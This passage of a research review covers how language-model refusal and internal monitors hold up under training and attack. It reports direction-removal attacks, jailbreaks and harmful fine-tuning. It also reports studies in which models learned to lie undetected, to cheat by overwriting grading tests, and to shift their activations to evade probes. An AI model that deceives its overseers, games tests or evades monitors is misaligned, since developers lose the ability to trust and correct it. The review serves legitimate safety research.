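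None of these responses help a user with a harmful purpose, but a refusal would be clearer than a page of broken text to someone who asked an ambiguous question in good faith. The models refused at most 6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and their answers in the honesty experiments stayed coherent and relevant.

Because of the lack of refusals, a monitor for the decision to refuse would probably detect very little in these models, so a developer would have to monitor harmfulness instead. Even then, wording could cause false alarms. In one of the trained model's harmless recipes, a newly fitted probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb", so a monitor that pools scores by taking the maximum might flag the whole recipe.

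The trained models resisted two standard jailbreak attacks well. With 16 updated probes, harmfulness scores under attack were 0.01 for Mistral and 0.07 for Llama, while standard Llama scored 0.10 under one attack and 0.59 under the other. Neither attack was adapted to the training method, so an attack designed for it might work better.

Ordinary fine-tuning did much more damage. After the researchers fine-tuned the 16-probe Llama model on 400 harmless conversations, its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while standard Llama's rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that further training overrides the small update that made the model safe. The new safety therefore survives a deletion that defeats ordinary safety training, but is more vulnerable to routine fine-tuning. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could lose this safety without anyone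 attempting an attack.

### When a detector teaches honesty and when it teaches evasion

How training uses the detector also affects whether a model becomes honest. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a probe only to help label training data. They imagined human labellers who prefer a convincing lie to the truth unless a lie detector warns them. In their scheme, an undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers.

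If the detector catches a share p of all lies, a lie chosen at random earns on average

2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

A random lie earns more than the truth only if p is below one third. Yet one training algorithm produced models that lied in over 85% of their answers once p fell below roughly 0.7 to 0.75. With p at 0.57, a random lie would earn only 0.29, but 93% of the answers were lies, so the model must have learned which lies escape detection.

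That algorithm was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training reinforces the ones with above-average reward. Cundy and Gleave also tried DPO, which trains the model on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, and deception stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. They attribute the difference to exploration, since a model that tries out its own answers can discover which ones fool the detector and has little opportunity to do so when it learns from fixed pairs.

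The strength of the KL penalty also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty kept the GRPO model mostly honest, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With a very weak penalty, the answers collapsed into a single evasive template. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the penalty's strength made much less difference. Cundy and Gleave therefore recommend detectors that catch over 90% of lies, algorithms with little exploration, a strong penalty for moving away from an honest model, and a separate monitor not used in training.

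The Zurich and Tübingen method goes against the advice on exploration, because the model writes its own answers at every step. The method succeeded with updated probes and failed with frozen ones, although both versions used the KL penalty. But the two studies allowed different kinds of evasion. Cundy and Gleave's detector read the original model's activations, so a model in training could evade it only by changing its words. The Zurich and Tübingen probe read the activations of the model being trained, so that model could also evade it by shifting its activations.

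*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque et al., 2026) studied deception probes in reinforcement learning and found that training could lead to either honesty or obfuscation. According to *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), that work found that models shift their activations in ways that evade a probe when training optimizes directly against it through the loss, but did not find this effect when the probe's output only reduced the reward. The difference seems plausible, because a gradient gives the direction in which to move the activations, while a reward only indicates whether an answer did well.

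Wong and colleagues' own experiments contradict it. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems where the model could cheat by overwriting the tests that graded its code, and reduced the reward whenever a frozen probe flagged an answer. In most runs, the model learned to cheat anyway. It first settled on forms of cheating that the probe would have missed even with the original model's activations. The activations shifted to lower the probe's score only after cheating had become common. So a penalty on the reward alone can cause this shift, at least in a model of this size.

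In the same study, an artificial monitor that made mistakes at random and had 70% accuracy did as well as, or better than, real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a real monitor's mistakes because they recur on the same kinds of answers, but random mistakes have no pattern to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training may therefore be a poor guide to how long it will keep working when a model is trained against it.

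Training the probe on better examples helped only partly. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating answers from three earlier runs. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model never learned to cheat, and its activations did not shift in a way that evaded the probe. When they changed the order of the training data, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the activations shifted about as much as they had with the original probe. A developer checking only the model's behavior would not have noticed that the monitor was becoming unreliable.

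Discarding flagged answers from training, instead of penalizing them, prevented the shift in activations, but it didn't prevent the model from learning forms of cheating that the probe already missed. Discarding is therefore safer than penalizing if the developer also wants to use the probe as a monitor later, though it may do less to change behavior.

All these models learned to evade a monitor used in their training. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can also teach a model to evade monitors it has never encountered.

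### The dispute over training on internals

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, he worries that a model may learn to evade the tools used to audit it without behaving any better. The model would then appear safe, and its developers would have no reliable way to discover that it isn't. The frozen-probe runs are a clear example of this evasion.

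Neel Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and coauthored the study of cheating on programming problems, defends research on such training in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026). He argues that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behavior but forbid training on internals. Some aims may also be easier to specify through internals, such as getting a model to behave well for the right reasons and not only because it knows someone is watching.

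Nanda accepts that there is a serious argument for keeping interpretability as a test set, which developers use to check a finished model and never to train it. But he thinks nobody has yet shown that it works well enough for this, and he says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. That weakens the case for protecting these tools at any cost, though training could still damage a tool before researchers have made it reliable.

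He also argues that training against a probe should work even if the probe can be evaded, as long as evading it is harder than learning the desired behavior, because training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss. This fits a result from Wong and colleagues. Without a monitor, every run learned to cheat on hard programming problems, but only 60% did on easier ones, presumably because honest solutions earned rewards more often.

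Nanda expected that regularly retraining the probe would make the method more effective, but he worried more about retrained probes than frozen ones because they might push a model toward representations that no probe can easily read. After training against a frozen probe, he expected that one could probably just fit another. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers later tested his prediction about frozen and retrained probes.

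The results support his claims about frozen probes and effectiveness, but so far not his main worry. The best new probe worked about as well after training against updated probes as after training against frozen ones. But the harmfulness runs lasted only 50 steps, on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the researchers retrained the probe from scratch at every step, harmfulness became harder to read in some later layers. Longer training might extend that loss to more of the model, and a developer who tested only the best layer could miss the early signs.

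A commenter on Nanda's post objected that training against activations leaves developers with nothing else to check. Developers who train against behavior can still check the chain of thought, and if they train against that too, they can still check the activations. Nanda replied that there is more than one way to monitor internals. For example, non-linear probes might still work after linear ones fail, and so might probes for other concepts.

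*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* similarly argues that training against one monitoring method can be a reasonable trade if other reliable methods remain, but is dangerous if none do. The evidence is mixed on whether monitors left out of training stay reliable. In the Zurich and Tübingen study, a linear probe could still detect harmfulness after the model was trained against non-linear probes. But when Wong and colleagues trained models against a language model that judged their answers, that judge's accuracy on those runs fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%.

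Keeping probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will keep working either. In another experiment, Wehner and Fritz used DPO to reduce toxicity, with either a text classifier or probes choosing the preferred answers. Newly fitted probes had an AUROC of 0.77 after training with the classifier, compared with 0.93 after training with one probe and 0.99 with ten. These are again single runs on a small model, and they warn that the results are noisy. But if the pattern holds, a developer who avoids training on internals would still have to refit and retest the monitor after every round of ordinary training.

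## Experiments that spread refusal more widely

Probe-guided training produced models that resist direction removal, but those models rarely refuse. Other researchers keep explicit refusals and try to make them depend on more of the model. Their methods spread refusal over neurons, directions, or the tokens of the answer, but spreading it over one of these can leave it concentrated in another.

### Neurons: distributed safety alignment

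In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) spread refusal over neurons with a method they call distributed safety alignment. The neurons are in each layer's feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. The layer multiplies each neuron's vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

The method starts by estimating how much refusal depends on each neuron. If L is the loss on a refusal and a is a neuron's activation, setting a to zero changes the loss by about

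ΔL ≈ −a · ∂L/∂a

A positive value means that the model would be less likely to refuse without the neuron. The researchers average the positive values over many harmful requests and rank the neurons of all layers together. They then switch off the top 8,000, about 1.5% of such neurons in Qwen2.5-7B, and retrain the model to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones using the remaining neurons. During training, they also switch off a random 15% of the remaining neurons for each token, a technique called dropout. All neurons are active again after training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than the original.

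Masking alone might move refusal to another small group of neurons, and dropout discourages this. Suppose refusal depends on neurons' contributions adding up to 10. If one neuron contributes all 10, dropout reduces the total to zero 15% of the time. If 100 neurons contribute 0.1 each, the total typically stays within about 0.4 of 10, because training scales up the surviving neurons to compensate for the missing ones. Spreading the contributions therefore gives a lower average loss.

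The strongest pruning test removes about 3,700 neurons, chosen separately for each model because refusal seems to depend on them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 313 harmful requests. It also gives accuracy on science questions (ARC), mathematics problems (GSM8K) and two multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA.

| Training | Harmful answers before pruning | Harmful answers after pruning | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA (two versions) |
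|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 279 | 59.2% | 73.6% | 46.5%, 62.6% |
| Ordinary safety training | 0 | 245 | 59.7% | 78.0% | 51.8%, 67.0% |
| SafeNeuron, an earlier neuron-level method | 0 | 183 | 58.4% | 71.0% | 51.0%, 67.1% |
| Distributed safety alignment | 0 | 9 | 62.6% | 80.7% | 52.0%, 68.8% |

Masking and dropout account for only part of the fall from 245 to 9 harmful answers. When Xie and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately, fine-tuning with only masking, only dropout, or neither gave between 21 and 38. Most of the improvement seems to come from the fine-tuning itself, perhaps because of its data or because it updates about three quarters of the model's weights.

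The number of masked neurons also matters. With 1,000 masked, the model gave no harmful answers after the same pruning test, but it answered only 32.5% of harmless prompts. It also gave 168 harmful answers after a second pruning method. With 8,000 masked, the model answered all the harmless prompts, and it gave only 4 harmful answers after the second method.

Better evidence of spreading comes from a test that repeatedly found and removed the neurons most important for refusal. The original model's refusal fell by a preset amount after 183 neurons were removed, while the retrained model's fell by that amount after 8,004. In another test, the retrained model gave only 39 harmful answers even after losing 10,191 neurons over three rounds. The preset amount may therefore have been fairly small, or the two tests may have chosen neurons differently.

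The method worked less well on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that also accepts images. With unsafe images, the retrained version gave 182 harmful answers before pruning and 231 after, while the original gave 283 before and 243 after.

Spreading refusal over neurons barely protected Qwen2.5-7B against direction removal. After the removal, the original model gave 299 harmful answers and the retrained one gave 289. Deleting one direction cancels every neuron's contribution at once, as in the earlier example of a shift spread over 4,096 neurons. Llama-3.2-3B did better. Its harmful answers after removal fell from 133 to 17, but ordinary safety training had already lowered them to 55.

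### Directions: learning to refuse without the refusal direction

Developers can protect refusal against removal of its direction by removing that direction during training. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) do this in about half of the training steps, and only for harmful requests. The model must still refuse, so it has to learn to use other information. Because the direction moves as the weights change, the researchers recompute it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.

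The table gives the share of harmful requests that models answered harmfully after the direction was removed. Ordinary refusal training uses the same data but doesn't remove the direction during training. Embedding-space training instead changes the vectors that represent the input tokens in the ways that make the model behave worst.

| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | Embedding-space training | Refusal-feature training |
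|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 36.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 64.4% | 18.8% |

Removal hardly affected the Llama model trained this way, which already gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without any attack. Its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 65.9 to 65.2. Each training step takes 50% more forward passes on average than a step of ordinary fine-tuning, while embedding-space training takes 11 times as many forward and backward passes.

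Unlike the neuron study, this one has a fairly clean comparison, because ordinary refusal training used the same data and was much less effective. But Yu and colleagues did not measure how many directions carry refusal after training, so the new mechanism could lie mostly along one other direction that the removal test didn't target. Some jailbreaks still worked, often by getting the model to reply in another language or in slang. The researchers suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied text.

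*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) removes a single direction computed before training begins. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, argue that both approaches mainly reinforce the existing refusal mechanism. They want refusal to be "fail-closed", meaning that it still works when one of its parts fails.

A model can have several refusal directions and still comply when one is removed. In the earlier two-direction example, the model refused when its projections on u and v added up to more than 5, and a harmful request contributed 3 units to each. Removing either direction left only 3 units, so the model complied. Coalson and Hong's method would remove u and train the model until it refused again, which might raise the contribution along v to 6. It would then remove both directions and train again, perhaps producing a contribution of 6 along a new direction.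 The contributions would now be 3, 6 and 6, and removing any one would leave at least 9, which is above the threshold of 5.

In each round of training, the researchers search for a direction whose removal disables refusal. They then train the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed from every layer and token. Another part of the loss keeps answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts.

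If every harmful request in the numerical example shifts the activation by 3, 6 and 6 units at the same layer and token, the three contributions combine into one shift of length 9, and deleting the direction of that shift would erase them all. Lasting protection therefore needs contributions at different layers or tokens, or contributions that vary between requests. Which of these options is used can greatly affect a probe, though it has little effect on the model's refusals.

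### Directions: varying how refusals begin

Labunets tried to spread refusal over more directions by changing only the training answers. Labunets fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, each used about equally often. The resulting models could differ in how often they refused, which would make the effects of removal hard to compare, so Labunets took the first checkpoint in each run that refused at least 60% of the questions.

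With more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank, especially in the middle and later layers. Removing the refusal direction also reduced refusals less. Labunets computed the direction from the same questions used to test its removal, which favors the attacker, so the effect probably wasn't weaker just because the direction failed to work on new prompts.

Labunets found a similar but weaker pattern without fine-tuning. Nine sets of 80 harmful prompts differed in how varied their refusals were, as measured by stable rank. In the sets with more varied refusals, removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate slightly less and increased harmful answers less.

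These results support the link between repeated openings and vulnerability to removal, but they come from one small model. Labunets did not test removing several directions together, and considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defense. The fine-tuning experiment also taught the model to refuse a harmless subject, so it gives no evidence about how well a probe would distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after such training.

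### Output tokens: refusing later and at greater length

Refusal can also depend too much on the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* calls this "shallow" safety alignment. Llama and Gemma base models, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful answers when the researchers started those answers with the first words of a refusal. So training can make a model look safe by changing little more than how its answers begin.

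To make refusal depend less on the first few tokens of an answer, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers to 256 harmful requests. Half of the answers started with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. When a test answer already contained 5 to 40 harmful tokens, the original model continued harmfully 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained model did so 3% to 5% of the time. On two sets of requests, an attack that optimizes the wording of the prompt succeeded 37% and 66% of the time against the original model, and still succeeded 18% to 19% of the time against the retrained one. A judge preferred the retrained model's answers to those of an older model 49.5% of the time, down slightly from 51.8% for the original.

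This training spreads refusal over output tokens, since safety now affects the model's next-token probabilities much later in a harmful answer. The later effect could come from many internal directions, or from one that stays active for longer. The study measured only the probabilities, so it can't distinguish these two possibilities.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model write an assessment before it decides whether to answer. The changes from training then spread across the assessment and peak near the token that states the decision. According to the paper, this removes the single point of attack at the start of a refusal. But the rest of the answer still depends on one decision, so an attack that changes the decision might be just as effective.

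In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* ("abliteration" is another name for direction removal), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models to give longer refusals. Each refusal starts with a neutral overview of the topic, then declines the request and explains why. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 4,289 of these refusals and 5,711 ordinary answers. The table shows refusal rates after direction removal and the distance between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless prompts.

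| Model | Refusals | Refusal rate after removal | Distance before removal | Distance after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard | 20.7% | 112.0 | 83.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | Extended | 92.7% | 74.6 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Standard | 15.1% | 100.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Extended | 90.9% | 79.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Standard | 13.6% | 76.3 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extended | 96.7% | 75.0 | 65.0 |

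The refusal rates may be somewhat inflated, because a language model judged whether each answer was safe or unsafe. An answer that gave the neutral overview without declining the request could count as a refusal, and so could nonsense. Removing the refusal direction made about 11% of the extended Llama model's answers incoherent and lowered its MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8. That damage also hinders anyone trying to misuse the model.

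Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the protection to a safety signal spread over many dimensions, but they did not count directions. The gradient argument from the theory section offers some support, because it implies that varied openings should produce lasting separate directions. The openings do vary here, since an overview of email spoofing starts with different words from an overview of shoplifting. But the model may also decide to refuse only after the overview. A direction computed before the answer begins could then miss the decision, even if refusal still depends on only one direction.

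The researchers also argue that extended refusals work because harmful and harmless prompts stay further apart after removal, but the Llama figures contradict this. The distance after removal is smaller in the extended model (61.0) than in the standard one (83.3), yet the extended model refuses more than four times as often.

These distances are the closest the study comes to testing a probe. Before any removal, extended refusals reduced the distance by a third in Llama and a fifth in Qwen2.5-3B, and hardly changed it in Qwen2.5-1.5B. If the variation between prompts stayed the same, a probe along the line between the averages would lose the same share of its signal. But if the variation shrank too, which is possible, the probe might work just as well.

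### A method that concentrated refusal instead

Training meant to make refusal more robust can also concentrate it. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's activations while teaching it to behave safely, which might be expected to spread refusal out. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. They disturbed activations at the fourth layer and compared the result with the standard chat model and a version that received embedding-space training.

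For each model, the researchers computed the differences between activations on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then measured how much of the variance in these differences lay along the two leading directions. They also removed each model's own refusal direction and tested the modified model on 520 harmful requests.

| Training | Variance along the leading direction | Along the two leading directions | Refusals after removal (95% interval) |
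|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49% | 54% | 20.4% (16.9–23.9%) |
| Embedding-space | 44% | 49% | 38.1% (33.9–42.3%) |
| Latent adversarial | 54% | 74% | 16.9% (13.7–20.1%) |

The intervals for standard and latent adversarial training overlap. If we treat the two results as independent samples, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 15% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that latent adversarial training made removal more effective, although Abbas and colleagues describe that training as notably worse than the baseline. The advantage of embedding-space training is much clearer.

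Most of the combined increase from 54% to 74% comes from the second direction, whose share rose from about 5% to 20%. The leading direction's share rose only from 49% to 54%. Deleting one direction can leave the other in place, so the increase is less relevant to direction removal than it looks. The models with a larger share along the leading direction did refuse less after removal, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

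Yu and colleagues also tested latent adversarial training, using a Llama 3 8B model that other researchers had released. After direction removal, the latent-trained model gave harmful answers to 45.0% of requests, compared with 53.3% for the original model and 36.5% for the model with embedding-space training. Embedding-space training again worked better, but here latent training seemed to help slightly. The effect may depend on the model or on the version of the method.

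Plots of the Llama 2 activations suggest that latent adversarial training made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. If so, concentrating refusal didn't make harm easier to detect in this model. But each plot shows only two of the thousands of directions a probe can use, so the prompts might still be easy to separate along another one.

### Why resistance to removal says little about a probe

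Xie, Yu, Abu Shairah, Abbas and their colleagues did not test a runtime monitor on their retrained models, nor did Labunets or the study of shallow alignment. Coalson and Hong describe detectors that read internal states as complementary to their training. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* fit new probes after probe-guided training, and they still worked.

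A removal test can't replace a test of the monitor, because models that respond identically to removal can differ greatly in how easily a probe can monitor them. Suppose every harmful request shifts model A's activations by 8 units along direction u at layer 10 and, separately, by 8 units along direction v at layer 20. Either shift is enough to make the model refuse. If someone deletes u, it still refuses because of the shift at layer 20.

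In model B, weapons requests shift the activation 8 units along u, and fraud requests shift it 8 units along a perpendicular direction v at the same layer. The model refuses if the shift is longer than 5 units. The average shift points halfway between u and v, and deleting that direction leaves each request with a shift of 5.7 units, so model B also keeps refusing.

With the same variation as in the earlier single-group example, a probe at layer 10 of model A reads the full 8 units and has error rates of about 0.003%. A single probe along the average shift in model B reads only 5.7 units, and each error rate rises to about 0.2%. Duplicating the refusal signal therefore doesn't weaken the monitor, but dividing it between kinds of request makes the monitor less accurate and more dependent on having examples of each kind. If an insider deletes the average direction, model B still refuses, but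 the single probe stops working.

Finally, the training might change refusal but leave the model's recognition of harm almost untouched, as harmful fine-tuning did in the study by Zhao and colleagues. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They fitted probes to the activations of six safety-trained models, then fine-tuned the models on 100 harmful examples, which almost eliminated refusals. Without being refitted, the probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 tests.

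As in earlier studies, the ability to separate these prompts seems to come mostly from pre-training. Probes reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.94 in three base models and 0.95 to 0.98 in their safety-trained versions. This strengthens the earlier suggestion that developers can spread refusal more widely without making a harm probe much worse. Some of the probes' performance may reflect vocabulary, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84. A probe that reads the decision to refuse would be more likely to get worse, because the training changes that decision.

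The signal can also extend further into an answer than refusal does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the formatting tokens that normally come before an answer and inserts them at later points in the response. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to separate at these tokens as the response grew longer, and the signal was much clearer there than at the response's own last token. A probe may therefore still find a strong signal late in an answer when the model's refusal is shallow.

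However, a probe that still ranks prompts correctly can fail at its old threshold. In 49 of the 72 tests by Lee and colleagues, the frozen probe classified at most 60% of prompts correctly because fine-tuning had shifted the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together. Resetting the threshold with harmless prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%. Training that strengthens refusal also changes the activations, so it could cause the same problem. A developer who uses such training would need to recheck the monitor's threshold on both harmful and harmless requests, even if the probe's AUROC hasn't changed.
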